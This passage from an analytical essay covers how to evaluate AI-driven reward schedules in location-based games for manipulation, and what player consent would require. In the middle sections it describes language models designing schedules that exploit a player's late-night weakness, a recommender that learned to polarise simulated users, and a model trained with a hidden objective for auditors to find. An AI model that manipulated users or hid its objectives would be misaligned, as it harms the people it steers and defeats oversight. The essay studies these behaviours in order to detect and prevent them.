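Next, the company randomly assigns some players to a neutral schedule, such as one that puts the same creatures at randomly chosen waypoints. The evaluator compares how many players in each group visit the sponsored cafés and how much they spend. The evaluator can also count visits to rival cafés nearby, to find out whether the system brought in new customers or took them from those rivals.

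A player on the neutral schedule may follow a friend from the other group to a creature outside the café, which makes the two groups look more alike than they should. The company can reduce this problem by putting friends in the same group. If everyone sees the same creatures on a shared map, the company can't give individual players different schedules, so it would have to assign schedules at random to neighbourhoods or weeks instead.

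The number of players needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 20% of players on the neutral schedule visit a certain café, and the evaluator wants to be able to detect a rise to 25%. The number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.20 and p₂ is 0.25. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if the system has no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,100 people per group.

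Smaller effects require much larger trials. Detecting a rise of 2.5 percentage points instead of five takes about 4,200 people per group, and detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% takes about 43,000. Assigning friends to the same group also means more people are needed, because friends tend to go to the same places. If friends come in sets of four and the correlation between their visits is 0.1, the original 1,100 per group becomes about 1,400. A game with ten million players a day could run any of these trials, but an outside research team would struggle with the larger ones.

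Evaluators should choose the cafés before they look at the results. If they test 100 cafés separately, about five will show a significant difference by chance even if the system does nothing.

### Separating timing from quantity

More players might visit a café simply because the system put more creatures there. To isolate the effect of timing, the evaluator can add a third group of players, who get the same creatures in the same places as in the system's schedule, but at randomly shuffled times.

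For example, 20% of players might visit the café on the neutral schedule, 23% on the shuffled schedule and 25% on the system's own. Of that rise of five percentage points, three would come from which creatures the system put where, and two from when they appeared. Detecting the two-point difference would take about 7,100 people per group. The evaluator should equalise the rewards the system offers, not the rewards players collect, because what players collect depends on where they go.

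The timing of rewards can affect visits for harmless reasons. Players may like creatures to appear at lunchtime because they have free time then. But a rule that limited only total rewards would miss harmful timing. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues warn that people with bad intentions could appear to meet even strict regulations while influencing users against their own interests.

### Changing who pays

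The company can run two copies of the system that differ only in whether Café A or Café B pays for visits. If the rare creatures gather around A in one copy and B in the other, the payments caused the difference. In the live game, the company could get similar evidence by pairing comparable cafés and randomly choosing which of each pair to treat as the sponsor each month. A system that learns from its score would need enough time to adapt after each change.

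Changing only the sponsor helps with a problem that *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) describes in language models. An auditor may be able to show that a model's answers differ from a reference model's, but not why. The operator might be using a different version of the model, hidden instructions or a different way of retrieving documents. Similarly, a cluster of creatures near a café could come from the AI system, an event that an employee set up by hand, or a change in the map. If two copies differ only in the sponsor and place creatures differently, the evaluator knows that the sponsor matters, though not which part of the software responded.

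If the rewards depend on what sponsors pay, the system is steering players for sponsors. That isn't necessarily wrong, since sponsors pay for this steering and the company may have told players about it.

### Telling players about the goal

The evaluator then sends some players, chosen at random, a message explaining that a café pays for their visits and that the system times when creatures appear to bring them in. Other players get an equally long message about something else. Each message goes to some players on the system's schedule and some on the neutral one, which makes four groups.

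If the system raises visits from 20% to 25% among players who don't know about the goal and has no effect on those who do, the trial needs about 2,100 people in each of the four groups to detect the difference. It also needs a question to check that people read the message, because an unread message would make it look as though disclosure doesn't reduce the system's influence.

If the effect disappears once people know about the goal, it depended on their ignorance, which on Strudler's account is a sign of manipulation. If the effect survives, it is harder to interpret, because players may be happy to visit the café in exchange for a creature, or they may find the reward hard to resist even though they know its purpose, like the recovering alcoholic in Gorin's example. The company could let informed players switch off the system's schedule. If many did, that would suggest they had been putting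 up with influence they did not want.

### What players lose

Random assignment also allows a fair estimate of how many rewards players miss because of the system. In the competition, people with little preference for either side found more rewards than the rest, by 3.4 on average with RaCaS and 2.0 with the other algorithms. But the two groups may have differed in other ways. Comparing everyone on the system's schedule with everyone on the neutral one avoids this problem.

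The size of the loss depends on the comparison. RaCaS participants lost nothing compared with choosing at random, but they did worse than people who faced the other algorithms.

Changes in players' time use and spending are also hard to judge. Suppose the system leads players to walk for 12 more minutes a day and spend $1.50 more a week on coffee. Someone who started playing to get fit might count the walking as a gain, while someone with a long commute might count it as a loss. Evaluators could ask players before the trial what they want from the game, then judge the results against their answers. If they asked only afterwards, they could miss that the system had changed what players wanted. Neither set of answers is always the right standard, so evaluators should ask both before and after the trial and report any difference.

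### Giving a language model the design job

Evaluators can examine a language model's plans before any player sees them. They might give the model 30 rare creatures to place over a month and a record of one player's habits. A sponsor wants her to visit its café as often as possible, but she has told the game that she wants to walk in the park and spend less on coffee. The record also shows that she finds rewards hard to turn down late at night and the next day regrets accepting them.

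To measure propensity, evaluators need something to count, as Akbulut and colleagues counted eight tactics in conversations. The experiments and examples of reward design suggest several features:

- rewards at a rival place that appear only when the player can't collect them
- the best rewards timed to a known weakness
- a countdown to nothing
- a streak that becomes more costly to break the longer it lasts
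- no mention of the sponsor, although the model could have included it

A schedule can have one of these features by accident, so evaluators should change a detail and repeat the task. If they change the record to show that she finds rewards hard to turn down at lunchtime, and the model then moves its best creature to lunchtime, it is probably using her weakness.

Each version needs many runs, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. If 30 of 100 designs target her weakness, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 21% to 39%. Evaluators should also vary the instructions. They could compare a model given only the sponsor's goal with one told to exploit the player and one told to put her wishes first.

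These counts measure only propensity. To measure efficacy, evaluators would have to test the designs on people, using the comparison groups from the earlier steps. Using simulated players would be safer for testing the worst designs, but the conversation tests suggest that simulated players can behave differently from real ones.

The evaluation also needs testing. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective before teams of auditors investigated it. Because the researchers knew the objective, they could judge whether the teams had found it. A game company could do something similar by building some systems that favour a café and some that don't, without telling the evaluators which are which. The share of each kind they flagged would show how often their method detects steering and how often it raises a false alarm.

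### Whether the system gains by changing people

Evaluators can also work out in advance whether a system would score higher if it changed people. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect the system's decision, the things it affects and its score. In the café example, one chain of arrows runs from where the system places creatures to the player's habits, then to her visits and then to the score.

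Everitt and colleagues use a thought experiment to define an incentive to control something, such as a player's habit. In it, the system follows a best strategy, but the habit develops as if the system had made a different decision, while everything else responds to the real one. If this would change the expected score under every best strategy, the system has an incentive to control the habit. The researchers prove that such an incentive is possible in a diagram exactly when a path runs from the decision to the score through the habit.

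The result is most useful for ruling incentives out. If the diagram has no such path through the player's habit, the system has no incentive to control the habit, whatever the numbers are. If there is a path, an incentive is possible, but the diagram doesn't show how strong it is. The evaluator must also know which arrows belong in the diagram. Somebody also has to decide which paths are unacceptable, because another path runs through where the player goes today, which the system is supposed to influence.

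A simulation suggests that learning programs can find and use these paths. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes work by Evans and colleagues on a program that recommended content to simulated users. The program learned to polarise users with its early recommendations so that later ones catering to their new views would succeed more consistently.

One remedy in *Agent Incentives* is to score a recommender on the clicks that a separate model predicts it would get from users with their original preferences. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the users. In the earlier café example, this would remove the streak's advantage, which came only from the player continuing to visit without a reward. A model of her original habits would predict no visits once the rewards stopped, so the streak would score −$5 over 30 days, while the steady reward of $1.50 would still score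 $15.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) develop this into a more general method. They call a part of the world, such as a person's preferences, "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it. A path-specific objective leaves out any part of the score that the system gains through its influence on something delicate.

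They illustrate this with a program trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but someone is standing on the path, and the program could push him into a river. An ordinary program pushes him and takes the short way. A path-specific objective calculates the program's score as if he were still on the path, so pushing him gains nothing and the program goes the long way.

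Removing a system's incentive to change people doesn't guarantee that they stay the same. Farquhar and colleagues also trained simulated recommenders on users who became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' preferences without making the recommendations much less accurate, but even random recommendations caused some change. Similarly, a game system with no incentive to create habits could still create them by putting creatures in the same place every day. Analysing a system's incentives therefore can't replace a trial.

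A trial can't replace the analysis either. A randomised trial over 30 days could show that the system increased visits to a café, but not how much of the increase came from changing players' habits. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't isolate effects of this kind beyond a single time step without further assumptions. The designers of a simulation can make those assumptions true.

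In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed estimating, before a new recommender is released, how it would change users' preferences. They trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict these changes, then compared the predictions with changes they considered safe, such as those that would happen without the recommender's interference. They tested the method on simulated users.

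A game company could likewise predict whether a new reward schedule would make players more attached to a café. The prediction would be least reliable for unusual schedules. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that a model of ordinary choices may predict poorly in situations that only an adversary creates. Someone must also decide which changes are safe. Carroll and colleagues concluded in 2024 that this question may have no definitive answer when people's preferences change.

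### Attractor Inversion and false alarms

In *Attractor Inversion*, George and colleagues propose a way to detect steering from people's past choices. An auditor fits a small neural network to each user's choices, with only four internal units to track what has happened so far. The network estimates how the user's preference changes after each choice and its result. The auditor then calculates a resting point, which is the preference the user would settle at if the same thing kept happening, such as choosing one option and getting nothing.

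In the two-option game, this resting point moved from log odds of −0.24 in ordinary play to +1.11 under the adversary, so the chance of choosing the same option rose from about 44% to 75%. George and colleagues found that only the resting points for unrewarded choices shifted significantly. They suggest flagging users whose resting points drift outside the range found in ordinary play.

The difference between ordinary play and the adversary is statistically clear (p < 0.001), but that doesn't determine how often the method would flag an ordinary player. The auditor partly controls this by choosing the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff flags 5% of ordinary players and catches 80% of steered players. If 100 of 10,000 players are being steered, the method would flag 80 of them along with 495 ordinary players, so only about one flag in seven would be correct.

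The real false-alarm rate could be higher than 5% if players change for reasons missing from the reference data, such as moving house, making friends who meet at one park, or growing tired of another. Even in controlled experiments without an adversary, preferences are uneven. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) used this kind of network to study choices by animals and people. A network fitted to one monkey's choices had a stronger resting preference for one option than the other.

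Resting points also depend on how someone learns. After a run of failures, one person may gradually become indifferent between the options, while another may reason that if this option is bad, the other must be good, and come to strongly prefer it. Both ways of learning are normal, but their resting points would be far apart.

The method also needs a lot of data from each player. In the animal experiments, Ji-An and colleagues needed 500 to 3,000 choices per subject before small networks predicted better than simpler models. Pooling data from many subjects reduced this to about 350 in one task, and the approach also worked for people who had made 150 to 200 choices each. A player who chose between two parks once a day would take about five months to make 150 choices.

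Simpler signs of steering, such as quick choices, are also ambiguous. RaCaS participants chose the target faster than the other option, and the difference in speed was related to how strongly they preferred the target. Quick choices might mean people have stopped thinking about the alternatives, but people also choose quickly when they know what they like.

Resting points would be more useful in a randomised trial than for flagging individuals. In a trial, house moves and changing tastes should affect both groups about equally, so if resting points drifted further on the system's schedule than on the neutral one, the schedule would be the likely cause.

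### Reward Reports

A company could make an evaluation much easier by recording what it built the system to do. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for this, called a Reward Report. "Reward" here means the score that trains the system, not what players receive. In the report, designers explain what they chose to score and why, what information and feedback the system uses, and when they will revise the report after seeing how the system performs.

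For the café system, the report would state whether the score counts all visits or only added ones, and whether payments from sponsors affect it. It would also state how many days count toward the score. In the earlier example, that number determined whether the streak raised the score. Regulators and civil society groups could use such reports to check a system's goals, and people could use them to challenge design choices in court.

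Gilbert and colleagues argue that companies' use of machine learning can work like reinforcement learning even when employees make the adjustments, so a Reward Report would also suit a game whose staff repeatedly change the rewards to increase visits. But a Reward Report describes the designers' choices. A company can write an honest one without knowing that its system has learned to exploit streaks, so evaluators would still need the logs and the trial.

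### Where the evaluation could fail

Every game has to put its creatures somewhere, so no schedule is perfectly neutral. Farquhar and colleagues face the same problem, because a path-specific objective needs a default for comparison. They suggest using what would happen under a trusted policy, how people tend to change on their own, or how they were at the start. In a game, these could be last year's schedule, the usual decline in players' interest, or players' habits on the first day.

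Last year's schedule may have favoured sponsors too. Random placement might send players to dull or dangerous places, which would make almost any other schedule look good. Evaluators can compare the system with several baselines and report whether the conclusion changes, but they still have to choose which baselines to use.

Personalised rewards can have a large effect on a few people but only a small effect on average. If a system raises the chance of a visit from 20% to 60% for one player in 20 and leaves it at 20% for everyone else, the overall rate rises only to 22%. Detecting that rise takes about 6,500 people per group, and two percentage points sounds harmless even though some players' chance of visiting has tripled.

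Evaluators could look separately at people whose earlier behaviour suggests they are susceptible, since earlier behaviour and susceptibility were fairly closely related in George and colleagues' analysis (a correlation of −0.60). They would have to choose this group before the trial, because if they search through many groups afterwards, some will seem affected just by chance.

Most of the steps require the company's cooperation. Without it, researchers could recruit players to record what appears on their screens, then compare what different people see at the same place and time. This could reveal that rewards are personalised, but not why, and it would miss any creature that appeared when no volunteer was looking. Researchers would also need many varied volunteers, since a system might treat keen players differently from casual ones.

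The hardest result to interpret would look like an ordinary improvement to the game. Suppose the system puts creatures closer to where players already walk, and visits to a café on the way rise from 20% to 25%. A manipulative schedule could produce the same rise. The company could reasonably call its change an improvement if the creatures stayed in the same places when a different café paid, players who knew about the goal kept coming, and those players got what they had said they wanted. The company would have to repeat these tests for as long as the system kept learning, because a schedule that was convenient for players at first could later exploit their habits.

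## What consent to being steered would require

A player who agreed to let a café pay the game company for her visit has much less to complain about than one who never knew. Medicine and research have the most developed rules for this kind of agreement. Before an operation, a doctor has to give the patient the relevant facts (disclosure). The patient has to grasp them (understanding), decide without coercion or manipulation (voluntariness) and be capable of making the decision (competence). A volunteer in a research study must also be able to leave at any time (freedom to withdraw).

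A walk to a café is far less risky than surgery, so nobody would expect players to sign a consent form before each walk. The five conditions still help show what a player's agreement might lack.

### Five conditions and one player

Niantic told businesses that they could "schedule extra traffic at desired times". A café that sponsors a gym might pick 3 p.m. for a raid because that is its quietest hour. Full disclosure would include telling the player why the raid was scheduled for that time.

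Players need more than a link to the terms of service to understand how they are being steered. The company could test their understanding by asking a sample of them to say who pays for the gym and what the company earns when they arrive. If a program sets the rewards and keeps learning, even its makers may not know what it will do next week. A player can still understand what the program is designed to achieve and what data it has about her.

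A player's choice is voluntary if she can refuse without losing much. If she walks past one gym, she misses out on a few items. But if she can refuse sponsored rewards only by giving up her account and years of progress, her agreement is much less voluntary.

Competence to consent is mainly a concern with children, but adults can also lack it temporarily. A player who accepts late-night rewards and regrets them the next morning can decide well at noon, so she should be asked for her consent then.

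A player can always withdraw her consent by deleting the game, but that is a crude option if she likes the game and objects only to the sponsors.

### Four separate agreements

When a player taps "accept" on her first day, the company may treat this as agreement to everything that follows. She could reasonably accept some parts and refuse others.

| What she might agree to | What she would need to know | How she could refuse |
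|---|---|---|
| Playing | The game uses her location and rewards her for going to real places. | Stop playing. |
| Being routed | The company chooses places and times in order to change where she goes. | Switch to a schedule that ignores her habits. |
| Having her visit sold | Certain businesses pay, and the company may earn money when she arrives. | Hide sponsored waypoints and collect similar rewards elsewhere. |
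| Having her data put to other uses | Who will use the data, and for what. | Keep the data out of those uses and go on playing. |

A player who wants more exercise might welcome being routed through parks but dislike the game selling her visits to sponsors. Another might not mind the sponsors, since they help pay for a free game, but object to a new use of her data.

A company has a fair argument for making sponsorship a condition of free play, as television channels do with advertisements. The argument is weaker for data uses unrelated to running the game.

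### Players' scans and delivery robots

In March 2026 Niantic Spatial announced that it would supply its positioning system to Coco Robotics, which operates delivery robots. Pokémon Go players had helped build that system. Nardi (2026), in *Pokemon Go Had Players Capturing More Than They Realized*, traces their contribution to autumn 2020, when Niantic added a feature called AR Mapping. It rewarded players for walking around a statue or building while recording it with their phone cameras.

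Software can combine many such recordings into a detailed 3D model. The positioning system then matches images from a robot's cameras to the model to work out where the robot is, to within centimetres. The scans don't reveal players' daily movements to the robots.

Players knew they were recording, because they had to hold up the phone and walk around whatever they were scanning. Scanning was also optional. Niantic said in 2024 that players had to go to a particular public place and choose to scan, and that ordinary play did not train its AI models. A player who skipped the task lost only the reward, so scanning was more voluntary than a lot of data collection.

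It is harder to defend the claim that players agreed to the later use of their scans. Nardi cites a section of Niantic's terms that gives the company wide rights over whatever players upload through its camera features, and he concludes that players accepted this when they installed the game. That may settle the contractual question, but players who installed the game in 2016 did so four years before the scanning feature existed, and they couldn't have learned from such broad terms that a delivery company would benefit. They could refuse to scan, but they couldn't easily let the game use their scans while refusing all other uses.

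Nardi suggests that players may not have realised what they were building. He has no survey to support this, and some players probably guessed. His objection that they worked for "in-game trinkets" is about fairness more than consent, since a person can knowingly agree to unfair terms.

A short notice on the scanning screen would have supplied most of what was missing. The company could have used it to list the uses it already planned and to promise to ask again before adding a different kind. Letting people withdraw would be harder, because once the company has merged a scan with thousands of others, deleting the original may change very little.

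### When employees had to play

Mollick and Rothbard (2013), in *Mandatory Fun*, tested what happens when people play a game they did not choose. They studied 242 employees at a fast-growing technology firm, where some salespeople had to join a basketball-themed contest and a control group did not play. According to strategy+business' *Forced Fun Is No Fun at All*, a sale to an already interested customer was a "layup" worth a few points, and harder sales earned more.

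Employees who consented to the game felt better at work, while those who didn't felt worse. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Mollick told a conference that performance fell slightly among those who did not consent, with no matching rise among those who did. A company that looked only at the average could miss this difference, because if half the staff gained as much as the other half lost, the average would not change.

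In this study, Mollick and Rothbard measured consent by asking employees whether they had followed the game closely, understood its rules and found it fair. Those questions cover understanding and attitude, but not permission, which is what consent usually means. A salesman could answer yes to all three and still wish he had been free to refuse.

The researchers also didn't randomly assign who consented, so employees who already liked their jobs may have been more willing to embrace the contest and more likely to feel good afterwards. In a follow-up laboratory experiment, feeling that they had a say and believing that the game was legitimate were both important sources of people's consent. This suggests that a game company could win more acceptance by giving players real control, though it could also try to make them feel in control without giving them any.

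### Does telling people remove the effect?

Critics often assume that nudges work only on people who don't notice them. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that defaults, the options people get if they do nothing, "typically work best in the dark". *Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested this assumption with advance directives, documents in which people say what care they would want if they became too ill to decide.

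In *Warning* (Hagmann, 2014), participants filled in a hypothetical directive with some answers already ticked. The ticked answers favoured comfort for one group and prolonging life for the other. The researchers told some participants about the defaults before they began and the rest afterwards, when they could revise their answers. The notice also explained that another group had the opposite answers ticked, so nobody had reason to take the default as a doctor's advice. The defaults still affected people's choices.

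Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) found much the same in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, this time with real money. They used a default amount to encourage people to contribute toward cutting carbon emissions. Telling people about the default's likely influence, its purpose, or both did not significantly weaken its effect.

Labels on AI systems have had similar results so far. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports a 2026 experiment in which 2,610 participants talked to the same flattering chatbot. Some saw no label, some saw a banner identifying it as AI, and others saw banners that also warned about its behaviour, for example that it might agree with them when they were wrong. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The experiment was large enough to detect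 a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

These results don't show that people agreed to the influence. The study of advance directives assigned defaults at random, so the two groups should have had much the same wishes about dying. They still left different instructions, so some people must have given an answer they would not have given under the other default. Perhaps they had no firm view and were content with either answer, or perhaps they had a view and knowing about the default didn't help them act on it.

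If an effect persists after people are told about it, that is weaker evidence of a problem in a game than with a ticked box because, unlike the box, a creature is worth something to the player. But it doesn't prove that the player consented.

Asking people again after they learn about the steering can help. In the experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an e-book using a chatbot or a search page, then chose again after learning that some products were sponsored. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which summarises the results for 2,012 participants, reports that a chatbot that actively promoted sponsored books got many more people to pick them than prominent placement in search results did. But those people were not significantly more willing to give up their book for $1. They may have been happy with it, or a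 dollar may have been too small to reveal regret.

A game company could tell players about the sponsors and then ask each player whether to keep sponsored timing on. It should not preselect an answer. If it leaves the timing on and hides the switch in the settings, research on defaults suggests that many players will leave it on whether or not they want it.

People may also need a way to act on the information. Google put advertisements in its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request from the user was enough to defeat sponsored recommendations in 12 language models. In a location-based game, the equivalent might be a plain list of every nearby reward, sorted by distance, with the sponsored ones marked.

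### Children and the PEGI 16 rating

Pokémon Go's European age rating rose from 7 to 16 in October 2026. The ratings body, PEGI, has applied new criteria to newly submitted games since June, and the UK's Games Rating Authority then began applying them to existing games. VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026) reports that games with a lower rating move to 16 if they sell "paid random items", which are purchases whose contents the buyer can't know in advance.

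Egg hatching is the likely cause of Pokémon Go's PEGI 16 rating, according to Reynolds (2026), in *Pokémon Go now rated PEGI 16 following digital game classification update*. A player walks a set distance to hatch an egg without knowing which creature is inside, and can buy extra incubators to hatch more eggs at once. Theriault (2026), in *Some Pokemon And Nintendo Mobile Games Have Age Rating Raised In Europe*, notes that Brazil's rules on random purchases had already stopped incubator sales there by June.

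PEGI (2026) groups its new rating criteria under purchases, random items, incentives to keep coming back, and online communication. None of these covers a virtual creature that draws a child across a busy road or into a shop. The rules on incentives to return do bear on consent, though. A game that rewards players for returning is rated at least 7, but one that punishes them for staying away is rated at least 12. PEGI evidently thinks that losing something puts more pressure on a child than missing a bonus.

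An age rating is also weak evidence of who is playing. Apple, which doesn't use PEGI, still listed the game as suitable from age 9. In PEGI's survey, half of the parents who knew its labels said they always followed them when buying games, and a quarter said they sometimes did.

A parent can consent for a child, but usually does so once, at home, and may not be there when a rare creature appears across the road. Fixed limits on where and when a game may place rewards would protect children better than another consent screen would.

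### Rewards that change the person who agreed

A streak can itself be the reason a player consents to continuing it. Suppose a player agrees to daily rewards on the first day, and the company asks again on day 60. She says yes because she would hate to lose 60 days of progress. The company can infer from her second answer that the streak worked, but not whether she is glad she started.

She might be glad, like the physiotherapy patient who comes to value her exercises. The company could find out by letting her stop without losing anything. It could freeze her streak for two weeks, keep her progress and then ask whether she wants to resume. It could also ask on the first day how much she wants to play, and remind her when she plays more than that.

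Consent is harder to get when the rewards keep changing. Niantic doubled the interaction distance, cut it in some countries and restored it, all within about 17 months. A learning system could change its rewards every few minutes, too often for a player to approve each change. She could instead approve the limits: the system's goal, which of her data it uses and whose money is involved. The company would ask again only before going outside them. Bike Angels works much like this. Riders accept the programme's purpose when they join, so the map of points can change often without surprising anyone about what it is for.

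### People who never agreed

The crowds affect neighbours who get none of the rewards. In 2016 Jeffrey Marder, a homeowner in New Jersey, sued Niantic after strangers knocked on his door and asked to catch a creature in his back garden. Other property owners brought similar claims for trespass and nuisance.

In a 2019 settlement, Niantic agreed to try to resolve complaints within 15 days and to remove a waypoint within 40 metres of a single-family home if the homeowner asked. It also agreed to remind players to be considerate when more than ten gathered for a raid.

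The 40-metre limit matched the distance from which players could then use a waypoint. Niantic later doubled that distance, so a player could stand at someone's front gate and use a stop 60 metres away, beyond the limit. The settlement also left it to residents to notice the game, find the form and complain.

Some of the people hurt in the crashes near PokéStops may never have played the game. The company can't ask passing drivers for consent, asking every resident in advance would be impractical, and players can't consent for either group. People outside the game therefore need protection that doesn't depend on consent, such as keeping rewards away from front doors and dangerous roads and removing waypoints quickly on request.

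### What the law asks for

Advertising law mostly requires companies to disclose that they are advertising, not to get consent. The US Federal Trade Commission treats an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead people about whether it is an advertisement, and if this matters to their choices. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 likewise forbids hiding the commercial purpose of a practice if that could change what a consumer decides. In *Trento Sviluppo*, a 2013 case about a supermarket promotion, the EU's Court of Justice held that entering a shop counts as such a decision. An unlabelled reward that leads a player into a café could therefore breach the directive even if she buys nothing.

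The law on personal data comes closer to the five conditions. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. But companies can often process data without consent, for example when they need it to provide a service. The regulation also covers only data about identifiable people. That clearly includes a player's location history but may not include a 3D model of a statue, although the original recording could include passers-by.

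On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive. Parliament and the member states can still change the proposal, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would ban online interfaces likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers", whatever kind of business runs them. A misleading countdown would be an easy case, but a hidden reward schedule would be harder because the map shows every creature accurately and the manipulation lies in the timing. Much would depend on whether courts treated the schedule as part of the interface.

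Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would also treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A practice that kept someone playing could then be unfair even if they spent no money.

Article 17 would require companies to let people switch off features that encourage compulsive use, including streaks. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, the rule would cover both features designed to have this effect and those that a company could reasonably foresee having it. It could therefore apply to streaks that a program discovers by trial and error.

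The Commission considered turning these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting businesses and users' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that this decision leaves people to protect themselves and could repeat the failure of cookie banners. She notes that 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to have to opt in. People who answer a consultation are not a random sample, but the experiments on defaults support her worry. She also warns that a company might defend manipulation by pointing to its off switch.

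Players under 18 would get stronger protection. Games aimed at them could not sell random rewards, and companies could not use profiling to target advertisements at anyone they were reasonably certain was a minor. *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026) reports that industry groups read the draft as treating every game rated below PEGI 18 as aimed at minors. On that reading, Pokémon Go's new rating of 16 would bar it from selling random rewards. The ban would not affect free creatures, because it covers only rewards that people pay for.

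An adult who finds rewards hard to refuse late at night would get less help, because the draft recognises vulnerability that comes from circumstances only if the circumstances are grave enough to impair the person's judgment. The Commission's impact assessment preferred an option that included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising leaves that ban out.

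### Is playing itself consent?

One could object that all this is too elaborate, because players chose the game, know that it sends them to places, and can stop. The game designer Sebastian Deterding, who spoke at the same conference as Mollick, said that when he plays for leisure, he chooses a game that suits his mood and switches it off when he no longer likes it. Being sent somewhere is the point of a location-based game, and asking permission before every reward would spoil it.

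A player who sees a reward at an ordinary waypoint, walks to it and collects it has shown her agreement better than any consent form could. But playing can show agreement only to what players know about. Someone who believes that creatures appear at random has not agreed to have their appearances scheduled around her habits. And if a reward works by making it hard to stop playing, her continuing to play can't be evidence that she agreed.

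People can also agree not to know something. Volunteers in drug trials accept that they won't learn whether they are taking the real drug. A player could likewise ask the game to get her to walk more without telling her how. Her consent is valid if she chose the goal, knows roughly what methods the game may use and can find out afterwards what it did. It would not cover a café that used the same hidden methods to sell her coffee.

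The agreement a company needs therefore grows as its steering becomes more personal and harder to see:

1. For a visible reward that is the same for everyone, playing is enough, provided that the game describes the reward accurately and players can easily pass it by.
2. For a sponsored waypoint, the company should name the sponsor on the map, before the player sets out, and explain in plain words that businesses pay for visits.
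3. If a sponsor also chooses the time of a reward, players should know this and be able to get similar rewards without it.
4. If the company uses a player's own movements to choose her rewards, it should ask her separately, with no answer preselected. She should be able to see what data it uses and refuse without losing her progress. A new sponsor-driven goal or a new use of the data calls for a new question.
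5. If rewards are likely to change her habits, she should set limits before they start, be able to pause without penalty and get the question again during a pause. Children should not get such rewards from a system that adapts to them individually.
6. If a schedule serves someone else's goal and works only because she doesn't know about it, or because she can't resist it, no consent screen is enough. Telling her would remove the effect in the first case and fail to protect her in the second, so the company should not use it.
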